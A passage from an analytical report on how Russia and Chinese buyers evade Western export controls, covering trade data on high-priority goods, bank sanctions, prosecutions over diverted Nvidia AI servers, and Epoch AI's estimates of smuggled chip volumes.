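Averages over thousands of products are less useful for judging the goods that the coalition cared about most. The EU, US, Britain and Japan share a Common High Priority (CHP) list of 50 customs codes, divided into six tiers. The first tier holds integrated circuits that Russia needs for precision weapons and cannot make. Two quarterly editions of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, from the Kyiv School of Economics (KSE), track Russia's imports of the listed goods using other countries' reported exports. In the earlier edition, Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock (2026) found that these imports had fallen by more than half in value for an extended period and that direct exports from the coalition had practically stopped. In the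 next edition, Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026) put China's share at 75–85%, up from 25–30% before the war. For the first tier, Hong Kong replaced the Netherlands as the largest recorded source.

The third edition, KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (October 2026), adds records of individual import transactions, and its results look much worse for the coalition. Hong Kong's reported exports of high-priority goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the transactions suggest that the true volume roughly doubled. Russia's total imports of these goods may have matched or exceeded pre-war levels in 2023 before they fell in 2024. The estimate of China's share drops to between 50% and 70%. The estimated gap between official figures and actual trade is $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China, against less than $1 billion for the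 coalition.

Official statistics were least reliable for the places that mattered most. The United Arab Emirates publishes no product-level figures, though KSE earlier estimated that it supplied about 5% of Russia's high-priority imports in 2023. Anyone relying on Hong Kong's published statistics would have concluded that the controls were working there.

Microelectronics is also the only tier in which estimated imports stayed consistently above pre-war levels. In *Working Around Sanctions*, a brief for the French research centre CEPII, Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) found a similar pattern using another method. Countries outside the coalition fully replaced the lost supply for a third of sanctioned products, but for two thirds of the strategic ones, which the coalition most wanted to stop. A likely reason for the difference is that a government at war will pay almost any price for missile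 parts, while consumers will not do the same for ordinary goods. According to OSW, a Warsaw research centre, China's own customs data show $1.9 billion of high-priority goods going to Russia in the first half of 2025, and the KSE comparison suggests that the real figure may be higher.

### What Russian buyers paid

Sellers charged Russia more, but estimates of the extra cost range widely. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland paper, found that prices had often risen drastically even for goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. For ball bearings, which are on the high-priority list, Fortune (2025) reported from the paper that the value of Chinese sales to Russia rose by 76% between 2021 and 2024 while the quantity fell by 13%. The price per bearing doubled, which accounts for all of the rise in value.

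| What is compared | Price difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctioned goods from China to Russia, 2024 against 2021 | +87% (median) | Korhonen and Simola |
| Western brands against neutral brands of the same product, after the sanctions | about +25 percentage points | Chupilkin and colleagues, customs records |
| Exports to Russia from Armenia, Kazakhstan and the Kyrgyz Republic, before and after | about +70% | Chupilkin and colleagues, export data |
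| High-priority goods from China, Russia against China's other customers, 2025 | about +300% | Risinger and Hilgenstock |
| High-priority goods from all suppliers, Russia against the rest of the world | under +50% for most of the war | Risinger and Hilgenstock |

A premium of 300% means four times the price. The figure weights goods by the number of items, so large numbers of cheap parts can dominate it. Russia was also already paying China more than other customers did in 2021. Risinger and Hilgenstock warn that such results depend heavily on how one treats outliers and mixed units.

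A Chinese factory can charge Russian customers more for its own bearings because they have few alternatives. These sales break no Chinese law, so the Chinese premium is also not a smuggler's mark-up. The modest premium on Western brands is closer to what evaders earn. By the evader's condition, a 25% mark-up with route costs of 10% pays only if traders lose fewer than about one shipment in eight. If the traders were roughly breaking even, they did not expect officials to catch them often.

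### Listing traders and goods

Coalition governments have put many individual trading firms on sanctions lists, but indirect evidence suggests that the lists lagged behind the trade. Almost a quarter of Russia's imports of sanctioned Western brands used a combination of product, brand and exporting country that did not appear in the data before the sanctions. The import market for these brands also became less concentrated, especially for brands whose owners had announced that they were leaving Russia. A list of every trader active in 2021 would have missed much of this business. This is consistent with the fourth prediction, on the decay of name lists, though a proper test would follow listed firms and their successors.

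Companies that left Russia voluntarily had a similar problem. Sales of their goods fell further than those of companies that stayed, but traders in neutral countries took a larger share of the remaining sales.

The list of high-priority codes covers goods, so changing a company's name doesn't get around it. Exporters, banks and customs officers use it to identify which shipments to question. An evader could give the goods another code, as importers in China did to escape tariffs. To check for this, Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov tracked similar but unsanctioned products under the same four-digit headings, and concluded that false codes did not play an important part overall. Traders probably had little need for them, because where the sale to Kazakhstan is legal, it is enough to lie about the destination.

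No study isolates the effect of the list itself. The coalition listed these goods because Russia needed them, so the strong recovery in their trade does not prove that listing them was useless.

The EU's restriction on transit offers a cleaner test. From February 2023 the EU barred dual-use goods from crossing Russia on the way to other countries, and it added industrial goods in June. In 2023 the amount of dual-use goods lost in transit fell relative to unsanctioned goods, but there was no such change for industrial or luxury goods. The rule made it harder to use a false destination but did not end the practice. It also burdened honest buyers in landlocked countries such as Armenia, which have few other routes.

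Contract clauses are the least tested of these tools. Since March 2024 the EU has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most countries outside the coalition. The studies by Egorov, Chupilkin and their colleagues end in December 2023, before the requirement took effect. In principle a clause binds only the first buyer, and a shell company loses little by breaking it. The clause is probably most useful for preventing exporters who ignore an obvious breach from claiming ignorance, but that depends on governments punishing exporters. American penalties have been small. YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia since January 2025. It also reports that the drone contained American chips dated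 March 2026.

### The threat to foreign banks

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which allows the US Treasury to sanction foreign banks that handle significant transactions for Russia's military industry (Morrison Foerster, *U.S. Authorizes Secondary Sanctions on Banks Supporting Russia’s Military-Industrial Base*). These are called secondary sanctions because they punish outsiders who deal with the target. A sanctioned bank can lose access to dollar payments, which for most banks are worth far more than any business with Russia. Banks therefore have much more to lose from being sanctioned than a small trading company has from being listed.

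Some evidence suggests that banks could help limit evasion. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay an exporter, and the banks at both ends have to check their customers. In 2022 and 2023, European exports of sanctioned goods to Russia's neighbours rose substantially less for products that traders usually sell with letters of credit.

Soon after the order, banks in Turkey, China, the Emirates and Central Asia began to delay or refuse payments connected with Russia, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. Turkish exports to Russia were 39% lower in January 2024 than a year earlier, according to a Reuters report cited by the finance blog Moneyness (2024), though this figure covers a single month and all goods. By spring, three large Chinese state banks were reportedly refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms, and banks wanted extensive paperwork for other Russian payments, according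 to BOFIT (2024), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies.

In 2023 India sold Russia about $1 million to $10 million a month of goods in one high-priority tier, which includes electronic components and navigation equipment. Monthly sales reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the US deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly sent a warning letter to the Indian Banks' Association. Sales still rose to a peak of $137 million in August, presumably because orders were already under way, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the threat was powerful. Other pressures on India may have contributed, but a 95% drop in one month is hard to explain without some sudden obstacle.

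In China the results were weaker. Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the premium that Russia paid there after the order, although one would expect suppliers facing a serious new risk to charge for it. Some Russian firms paid through third countries, at extra cost. The economist Ribakova (2025) told a US congressional commission in February 2025 that the threat had significantly hindered trade and payments between China and Russia. By August, BOFIT (2025) judged that Chinese and Russian firms had generally found other ways to pay. In *China's Support for Russia*, Deryugina and Shepotylo (2026) wrote in September 2026 that Chinese intermediaries and financial channels were still keeping goods and money moving.

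The bank order therefore seems to have worked fastest of these tools, but to have lost much of its effect in China within about two years. KSE estimates that high-priority imports fell in 2024, which fits this timing, but the estimate does not show how much of the fall the banks caused. The threat also had to be specific, since the Indian trade kept growing in early 2024 despite a general order and fell only after a warning to the banks involved.

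### Small chips and large servers

The Russian record supports the second prediction, that evasion moves when a route closes, and it adds a rough timetable. Russia immediately lost a large share of its supply when direct sales were cut off. Intermediaries built new routes within a few months, but about half of the lost supply had not returned by the end of 2023. The AI chip case, however, involves different goods and a different buyer.

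Many companies make the inexpensive, pocket-sized chips found in drones, and distributors sell them all over the world. Risinger and colleagues point out that China buys so many high-priority goods from the coalition that nobody could spot re-exports to Russia in the totals. By contrast, an AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, and one supplier, Nvidia, dominates the market. A manufacturer that sells a few hundred servers to an unknown company in Malaysia can ask where they are. A suitcase of cheap chips can also supply many drones, whereas training a large AI model takes thousands of advanced chips working together.

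The high price of servers also helps the smuggler. In the earlier example, a route that cost $300,000 to set up had to carry $1 million worth of goods to pay for itself. That would take only three or four servers, compared with many thousands of small chips.

Threats against banks may also be harder to use in China's case. A bank in Turkey or India could drop its Russian customers and lose only a small part of its business. Chinese customers are far too important for a bank in Singapore or Malaysia to drop, so it would have to identify payments for servers, which evaders could disguise. However, Russia could replace many Western goods with Chinese ones, while China has no comparable outside supplier of the most advanced AI chips and has to make any substitutes itself.

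Having one dominant supplier has not stopped resale to Russia. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia purchased more than €100 million worth of Nvidia chips*, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that Russian companies had bought Nvidia products worth that much since the invasion. *Over $108 Million in Nvidia Chips Reached Russia Despite Sanctions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the goods passed through more than 300 intermediaries in the Emirates, Thailand, Serbia, China and Finland. The sum would pay for no more than a few hundred large servers over almost five years, and some of the chips ended up in drones and cruise missiles rather than servers. The trade is small compared with demand in China, but Nvidia's dominance did not enable it to trace its products through so many small firms.

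## What prosecutions and investigations reveal about AI chip diversion

Trade records seldom show who was behind a diverted shipment, but criminal investigators can find out by seizing boxes, phones and bank records. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reviews five US prosecutions with 14 defendants, and Singapore and Taiwan have also brought cases. Most of these cases concern Nvidia's A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300, data-centre chips released since 2020.

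Much of the material below consists of allegations, few of which have gone to trial. In the United States, a criminal complaint is an investigator's sworn statement, and an indictment is a charge that a grand jury approves after hearing only the prosecution's side. A guilty plea is an admission only by the person who makes it.

### The Super Micro servers

The largest case concerns Super Micro Computer, a Californian company that builds AI servers around Nvidia chips. On 19 March 2026, prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment of three men: Wally Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The company noted in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that it is not a defendant.

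The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the allegations. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro sent the servers to its site in Taiwan, often after assembling them in the United States, and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. Company-1 had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Super Micro's staff had to approve the orders, so the defendants and Company-1 prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user.

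The $2.5 billion in this case is what Company-1 spent on Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025, though news reports often treat all of it as smuggled goods. Prosecutors put a value on only one period of the diversion, at least $510 million between late April and mid-May 2025, which is a fifth of two years' purchases in about three weeks. Diversion may have sped up, since prosecutors say the scheme became more brazen, or investigators may have traced those weeks best.

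Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts of conspiracy, to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the government and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). EconoTimes gives 12 November as the date of the plea agreement, which obliges Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

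Sun's guilty plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not establish every figure in the indictment or prove anything against Liaw. Liaw's lawyers can argue that Sun hopes for a lighter sentence. The court will sentence Sun in September 2027, after Liaw's court date.

### Front companies in Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles

The other American cases involve much smaller companies. In Tampa, Florida, the buyer was Janford Realtor, a property firm that had never completed a property deal. *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs* (Gerut, 2025) reports that police arrested four people in November 2025. Prosecutors say the group sent 400 A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand between October 2024 and January 2025, with false paperwork and fake contracts. The authorities stopped two further attempts, one with 10 supercomputers containing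 H100 chips and the other with 50 H200 chips. The firm received $3.89 million in wire transfers from China, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026).

The Houston case has firmer support because Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* states that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. Dennis reports that the shipping papers described the chips as "adapter modules" or "computer servers".

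Prosecutors also charged two men over an alleged related operation. Fanyue Gong, who owns a New York technology company, allegedly obtained chips through straw buyers, people who claimed to be purchasing for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Gong's workers then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with the name SANDKYAN, a nonexistent brand, and the export papers described the goods as generic computer parts. Without a model name such as "H200" on the box, an officer could not look up the export rule for the chip.

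The second man, Benlin Yuan, ran the Virginia subsidiary of a Beijing IT company. He allegedly recruited people to inspect the relabelled chips for a Hong Kong logistics firm and agreed to tell the inspectors not to mention China. After federal officers detained some of the equipment, Yuan allegedly discussed what story might get it released.

In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a computer company near Los Angeles. In *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), the U.S. Department of Justice accuses Lui of using false paperwork and third countries to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China. The papers named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. They looked valid because exports to those countries did not require a licence at the time, so a dishonest exporter needed only a plausible address there. The November 2026 rule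 now covers both countries.

### Singapore and Taiwan

Countries that chips pass through do not necessarily treat a breach of American export rules as a crime. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to server suppliers about who would use the machines. K Shanmugam, the minister for law, said the following month that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers, worth about $390 million, to companies in Singapore, and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. To prove fraud, prosecutors need only show that someone deceived the supplier, so they can act without tracing the servers to China.

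Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted nine people on 24 August 2026. According to EconoTimes, the prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with B300 chips entered China. If the allegation is right, more than half the servers reached China even in a case that the authorities discovered.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is the hardest case to assess. It imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit trade. That would make it the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia. C4ADS examined Megaspeed's corporate records and found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

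The possible ties C4ADS presents do not show that a Chinese parent controls the company. Chinese ownership would affect whether the purchases were legal under the 2023 ownership rule, but it would not show that any chip had moved. A Chinese-owned data centre in Malaysia may breach the licensing rule even if it keeps all of its servers.

Megaspeed's import total cannot show by itself that any chips are missing, but investigators could test for physical diversion by comparing the chips it imported with those they can count in its data centres. The comparison has to be quite precise. At about $230,000 a server, the average price in a large order from another prosecution, the $4.6 billion import total would buy roughly 20,000 servers. If a tenth were missing, they would be worth $460 million, almost as much as the servers that allegedly left for China in spring 2025 in the Super Micro case. A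 gap of that size could also have an innocent cause, such as networking equipment in the import figures, servers still in crates or resale to a lawful buyer.

EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives the official chronology of the Megaspeed case. The Commerce Department opened an inquiry in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents checked a site in Singapore with local police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. In its statement, the Justice Department did not allege wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials.

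On 8 December 2026, prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Super Micro case. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) announced an indictment that replaces the one from March and adds Shuwei Shao, whom CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) describes as the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company. Prosecutors allege that Shao, Liaw and Chang obtained servers and sent them to China for Megaspeed and other customers, according to Faisal's *US Charges Three Men Over Alleged $2.5 Billion Nvidia Server Diversion* (2026). Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. If prosecutors prove the charge, it will have been a customer for diverted servers, which is more serious than having unclear owners.

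### Who does what

The cases differ in size by a factor of several hundred, yet most have the same parts.

| Case | Third country | Label or paperwork | Intermediary | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Taiwan, then elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Unmarked boxes, false end-user records | Company-1, brokers | Sun's guilty plea, charges against the others |
| Houston | Claimed buyers in countries needing no licence | False goods descriptions, invented brand | Hao Global, straw buyers | Guilty pleas by Hsu and Hao Global, charges against Gong and Yuan |
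| Tampa | Malaysia, Thailand | False paperwork, fake contracts | Janford Realtor | Charges and court filings |
| Los Angeles | Malaysia, Singapore | Papers naming a destination that needed no licence | Lui's computer company | Indictment |
| Singapore | Singapore, then Malaysia | False statements to suppliers about the user | Companies in Singapore | Fraud charges |
| Keelung | Taiwan | No details in EconoTimes' account | No details in EconoTimes' account | Indictment |
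| Megaspeed | Singapore | Unclear ownership | Megaspeed, allegedly Shao | Corporate records, charges against Shao |

A customer in China supplies the money. A broker finds a company that can pass as the user, and that company places the order. Someone then changes the boxes or the paperwork, and a freight firm ships the goods onward, perhaps without knowing what they are. One person can fill several of these roles, as Hsu seems to have done. A large scheme may also need an insider at the seller who can get orders approved, a role prosecutors say Liaw and Chang played at Super Micro.

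The evader's condition assumed that the smuggler pays for the server and loses it if the authorities intercept it. That changes if the customer pays in advance. In Houston, money from China helped to fund the purchases. If the Chinese customer pays in full beforehand and cannot get a refund, since no court would enforce the contract, a smuggler with a mark-up of 75% and route costs of 10% earns 65% of the lawful price on every server, whether or not it arrives. The customer then bears the whole loss from a seizure, and the smuggler risks only prosecution. The filings do not include the actual terms, and customers who lost several shipments would presumably stop paying in advance. But prepayment would explain how firms with almost no capital could place orders worth tens of millions of dollars.

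### Comparison with duty evasion

The methods are familiar from customs evasion. Malaysia appears as a transit country in the Tampa, Los Angeles and Singapore cases, as it did in many EU and US duty cases. This fits Pitt's argument that lawful trade provides cover for smuggling, though Malaysia may appear so often only because investigators look hardest there.

An importer of dumped goods needs a shell company that can vanish before the final bill, even if nobody believes it is a real business, while a chip smuggler needs one that a manufacturer will accept as a customer. Much of the effort in the chip cases therefore went into deceiving the seller, through false contracts, user certificates and, in the Super Micro case, non-working replicas for the auditors. Deceiving customs officers was often secondary.

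None of the defendants is accused of changing the chips themselves. In the SANDKYAN case, the label changed, but the H200 underneath still did what the buyer wanted. Minor alteration, which caused much litigation over Mexican wire rod, does not appear in these criminal cases, presumably because manufacturers redesign chips openly and lawfully.

The punishments also differ, since conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act carries up to 20 years in prison, whereas most duty evaders only have to pay money. As Becker argued, prison can deter people who own nothing. In the Houston case, the local US attorney told a news conference that Hao Global was "a shell company that had virtually no assets or resources". The law allows a fine of up to twice the gross gain from the offence, but a company like that cannot pay it. Hsu, however, faced up to ten years in prison. The threat of prison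 does not reach Chang, who is in Taiwan, or the customers, who are in China.

Companies with assets have paid large penalties in other export cases. Gerut (2026), in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*, reports that BIS imposed a $252 million penalty on Applied Materials for shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. Cadence Design Systems agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology. A fine of twice the value of the goods is large enough to matter under the evader's condition. But neither case concerned AI chips, and in the AI chip cases prosecutors have charged individuals and small firms. Those cases therefore do little to test the prediction that liability works best on parties with something to lose.

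### How cases begin

Sellers catch some schemes before anything ships. In October 2023, according to a complaint described by Gerut, three men ordered 750 servers for $170 million through fake buyers in Thailand. About 600 of them contained chips that needed a licence for China. A company's compliance checks stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed. One of the men, Matthew Kelly, had drafted a pitch to potential partners that mentioned buyers in China. Another, Stanley Yi Zheng, replied: "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA." The authorities arrested Zheng in March 2026, and the other two surrendered a few days later.

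This is some of the best evidence that a manufacturer's or distributor's checks can work. It is also one-sided, because an order that fooled the checks would not have been refused and so would not appear in this evidence. Super Micro also had a compliance team, but it allegedly faced a founder of its own company, false records and a warehouse full of dummy equipment. Checks designed to screen outsiders are much weaker when a board member vouches for the customer.

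Other cases began with goods that officers detained or with informants. Shanmugam said that an anonymous tip led to the Singapore investigation. Journalists drew public attention to Megaspeed, but the Commerce Department had already opened its inquiry in 2024, before the press reports that counted imports through 2025. Researchers can also start from official records, as C4ADS did when it searched Chinese government procurement notices. It found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips were often part of larger contracts with companies that lacked credentials.

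After an arrest, much of the evidence comes from messages and cooperating defendants. Prosecutors have to show that defendants broke the law knowingly, which a customs form cannot prove. A message instructing a partner to remove every reference to China comes close to proving it. Sun's cooperation may also help, because a participant can explain what the others understood.

### How cases fail

David Rybicki, a defence lawyer quoted by Gerut, said that most investigations take years and that those now under way may not lead to charges for several more. The Super Micro scheme allegedly began in October 2023, but Liaw is not due in court until May 2027. Prosecutors can still punish people after such a delay, but these efforts mostly detected diversion and stopped only the shipments that officers seized.

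A change in policy put one Houston prosecution at risk of dismissal. President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, and the defence wanted to see the reasoning behind the decision. In June 2026, a federal judge ordered the Justice Department to hand over non-public White House communications on the policy, after indicating that refusal would warrant dismissal, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). Days later the judge, Kenneth Hoyt, withdrew the demand and delayed the trial, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports.

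A sale without a licence was a crime when it took place, whatever the government allowed later. But the defence had a reasonable point that might persuade jurors, because it is harder for prosecutors to call a chip a grave danger to national security once the same government lets Nvidia sell it to Chinese customers. Duty cases rarely have this problem, because the importer owes the money even if the duty later falls.

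EconoTimes reports that a court excluded key evidence in one of the five US cases, but does not identify which. A US judge can exclude evidence if, for example, investigators obtained it through an unlawful search. The defendants may still have broken the law, but the jury will not see part of the proof. Chip cases are vulnerable to this because proof of intent depends heavily on phones and private messages. Without that material, the remaining documents may show only a lawful sale to Malaysia.

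### What case files cannot show

Prosecuted schemes are a poor sample of all schemes because the authorities are more likely to notice those that are large, careless or reported by someone. Several of these defendants kept written records of their plans, and surveillance cameras filmed Sun preparing dummy servers. Smugglers who handled a few servers at a time, wrote nothing down and gave their partners no reason to report them would be missing from the case files.

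C4ADS's trade data suggest that chips are also diverted in small consignments. It identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. The average shipment was worth $268,000, roughly the price of one server. The American cases are mostly far larger, and the public accounts of them do not mention India as a transit country. C4ADS's records show smaller consignments on a wider set of routes than the indictments, which on their own give the impression of a few rings moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of goods through Southeast Asia. The records are also biased, because they include only shipments whose papers named the chips, and C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume.

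Jurisdiction also affects which cases appear in the sample, because American prosecutors can most easily charge people who live in or visit the United States, or who buy from American suppliers. If a Malaysian trader sells servers to a Chinese customer with no American involved, the sale may still violate US re-export rules, but the FBI may be unable to arrest anyone.

The case files also overstate interception rates, because they cover only groups that the authorities discovered. Officers in the Houston operation seized more than $50 million worth of chips. If all of them came from the $160 million worth that Hsu and others handled, officers stopped just under a third. In the Keelung case, 56 of the 130 servers (43%) apparently did not enter China. Either rate would make smuggling unattractive at a modest mark-up. But the rate for undiscovered groups is zero, so the average rate that a new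 smuggler faces must be lower, by an amount that cannot be determined from case files.

Adding up the sums in the cases does not give the size of the total trade either, so estimating it requires other evidence. Dennis gets roughly $974 million for four cases by adding the values of the servers allegedly diverted in the Super Micro case, the Los Angeles servers, and the chips exported or nearly exported from Houston to the wire transfers received by the Tampa firm. These are four different measures, and some of the goods never left the country.

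### Nvidia's statements

For years, Nvidia publicly doubted that smuggling mattered much. In May 2025, after Anthropic described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and alongside live lobsters, an Nvidia spokesperson told CNBC that these were tall tales. Later that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. According to prosecutors, half a billion dollars' worth of Super Micro servers had just gone to China. Nothing in the public charges shows that Huang knew this.

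By May 2026, Nvidia was arguing that smuggling its chips was not worthwhile. It told Gerut that large, complex systems without its service and support are "a recipe for failure", and that its own checks had led to prosecutions. The argument is partly convincing, since a cluster of thousands of chips needs maintenance and spare parts. But customers who repeatedly paid a premium must have expected the machines to work. By October 2026, US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's checks on its customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia announced a new compliance officer who would report to Huang and the board.

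Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) adds that Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls, and that a Justice Department official had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company.

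The later statement deserves more weight than the earlier ones. Nvidia earns the same revenue from a server whether it stays in Malaysia or travels on to China, so it loses nothing by denying diversion, while an admission invites tighter rules. By the time Huang testified, though, several indictments and a guilty plea would have made a denial difficult to sustain. His testimony adds little about the scale of smuggling, but it means that the dominant supplier no longer disputes that smuggling occurs.

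## Estimates of how many restricted chips reached China

Court cases establish that smugglers moved restricted chips to China, but nobody has counted how many arrived. Three research groups have estimated the number from prosecutions, press investigations and dealers' advertisements. The most detailed estimate, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), puts smuggling through the end of 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

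An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, measured by peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. An older A100 counts for about 0.3, and a B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, for about 2.5. The median estimate would be roughly a third of all the computing capacity in China and 3% of the world's. It covers only chips that physically entered the country, not those that Chinese firms rent abroad.

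### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch built two models, one of chips leaving lawful supply chains and the other of dealers selling them in China. Since almost every smuggled chip has to pass through both stages, the two models estimate the same quantity.

The diversion model starts with 12 alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The cases range from a student with six A100s to Super Micro, with 141,000 H100-equivalents. Super Micro and Megaspeed, with 111,000, together make up almost nine tenths of the H100-equivalent total.

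Epoch then makes three adjustments. It assumes that the reports are about 80% accurate, because some allegations are false or exaggerated. Because some diverted chips may never have reached China, it counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth of servers for Super Micro, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find in an audit for Megaspeed. Finally, to account for unnoticed smuggling, it assumes that about 25% of diverted chips came to light (the detection rate), with a range from 10% to 80%.

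Epoch takes its detection rate from research on tax evasion, for which it cites 25%, and corporate fraud, for which it cites 33%. It expects a higher rate for chips than for drugs because catching a repeat offender reveals earlier sales. This is reasonable, and prosecutors in the Super Micro case did trace two years of purchases. But chip smuggling may be harder to detect than tax evasion, because a tax office has a list of taxpayers to audit, while a shell company in Malaysia may never come to an investigator's attention.

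### The calculation by hand

A simple version of the diversion model needs only four steps.

1. Start with the 282,000 H100-equivalents in the alleged cases.
2. Count three quarters of the Super Micro chips (106,000), half of the Megaspeed chips (55,000) and all of the others (30,000). These are the midpoints of Epoch's ranges for the two large cases, and they leave about 191,000.
3. Multiply by 0.8 for the accuracy of the reports, which leaves 153,000.
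4. Divide by the detection rate. At 25%, the total is about 610,000. At 10% it is 1.5 million, and at 80% it is 190,000.

The estimate varies eightfold depending on the assumed detection rate, even with the same evidence. The resulting range is close to that of Epoch's full diversion model, which has a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from the detection rate. Epoch gives the upper limit for this rate as 80% in the main text but 60% in a footnote. At 60%, the lowest total would be about 255,000.

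The hand calculation is cruder because it tries only three detection rates and uses one value for every other input. Epoch's simulation calculates the total many times, drawing a random value for every uncertain input each time. This shows how likely each total is and includes cases where one input is high and another is low. Neither method can correct a wrong detection rate.

Megaspeed matters a good deal too, as the following totals show.

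| Share of Megaspeed's missing chips that reached China | Detection rate 10% | 25% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 million | 430,000 | 140,000 |
| Half | 1.5 million | 610,000 | 190,000 |
| All | 2.0 million | 790,000 | 250,000 |

The first row may now be the closest estimate. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, notes that Nvidia later visited more Megaspeed warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it has not said how many it found there. At a detection rate of 25%, removing Megaspeed lowers the total by about 180,000 chips, four times the number of Megaspeed chips counted as detected, because the calculation assumes three undetected chips for every detected one.

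According to Grunewald, The Information reported that a Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than all the chips in Epoch's database. The Information's report relies on two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how many of the chips Megaspeed had bought.

A single detection rate is also unrealistic, because large schemes are easier to notice. Suppose investigators detected 80% of the chips in schemes as large as the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases but only 10% of the rest. The total would then be about 400,000 instead of 610,000, with more than half coming from small operations.

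### Counting dealers

The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each sells. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so dealers advertise and talk to reporters. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors online and contacted 25 of them. Epoch assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, each selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It raises the upper limit per dealer to 40,000 a year for April to July 2025, when the United States had banned the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia designed for China under the earlier rules. It also assumes about 82% of smuggled chips go through such dealers.

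The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,570 chips per dealer. Multiplying them gives 118,000 chips for 2024, or 144,000 including chips that bypass dealers.

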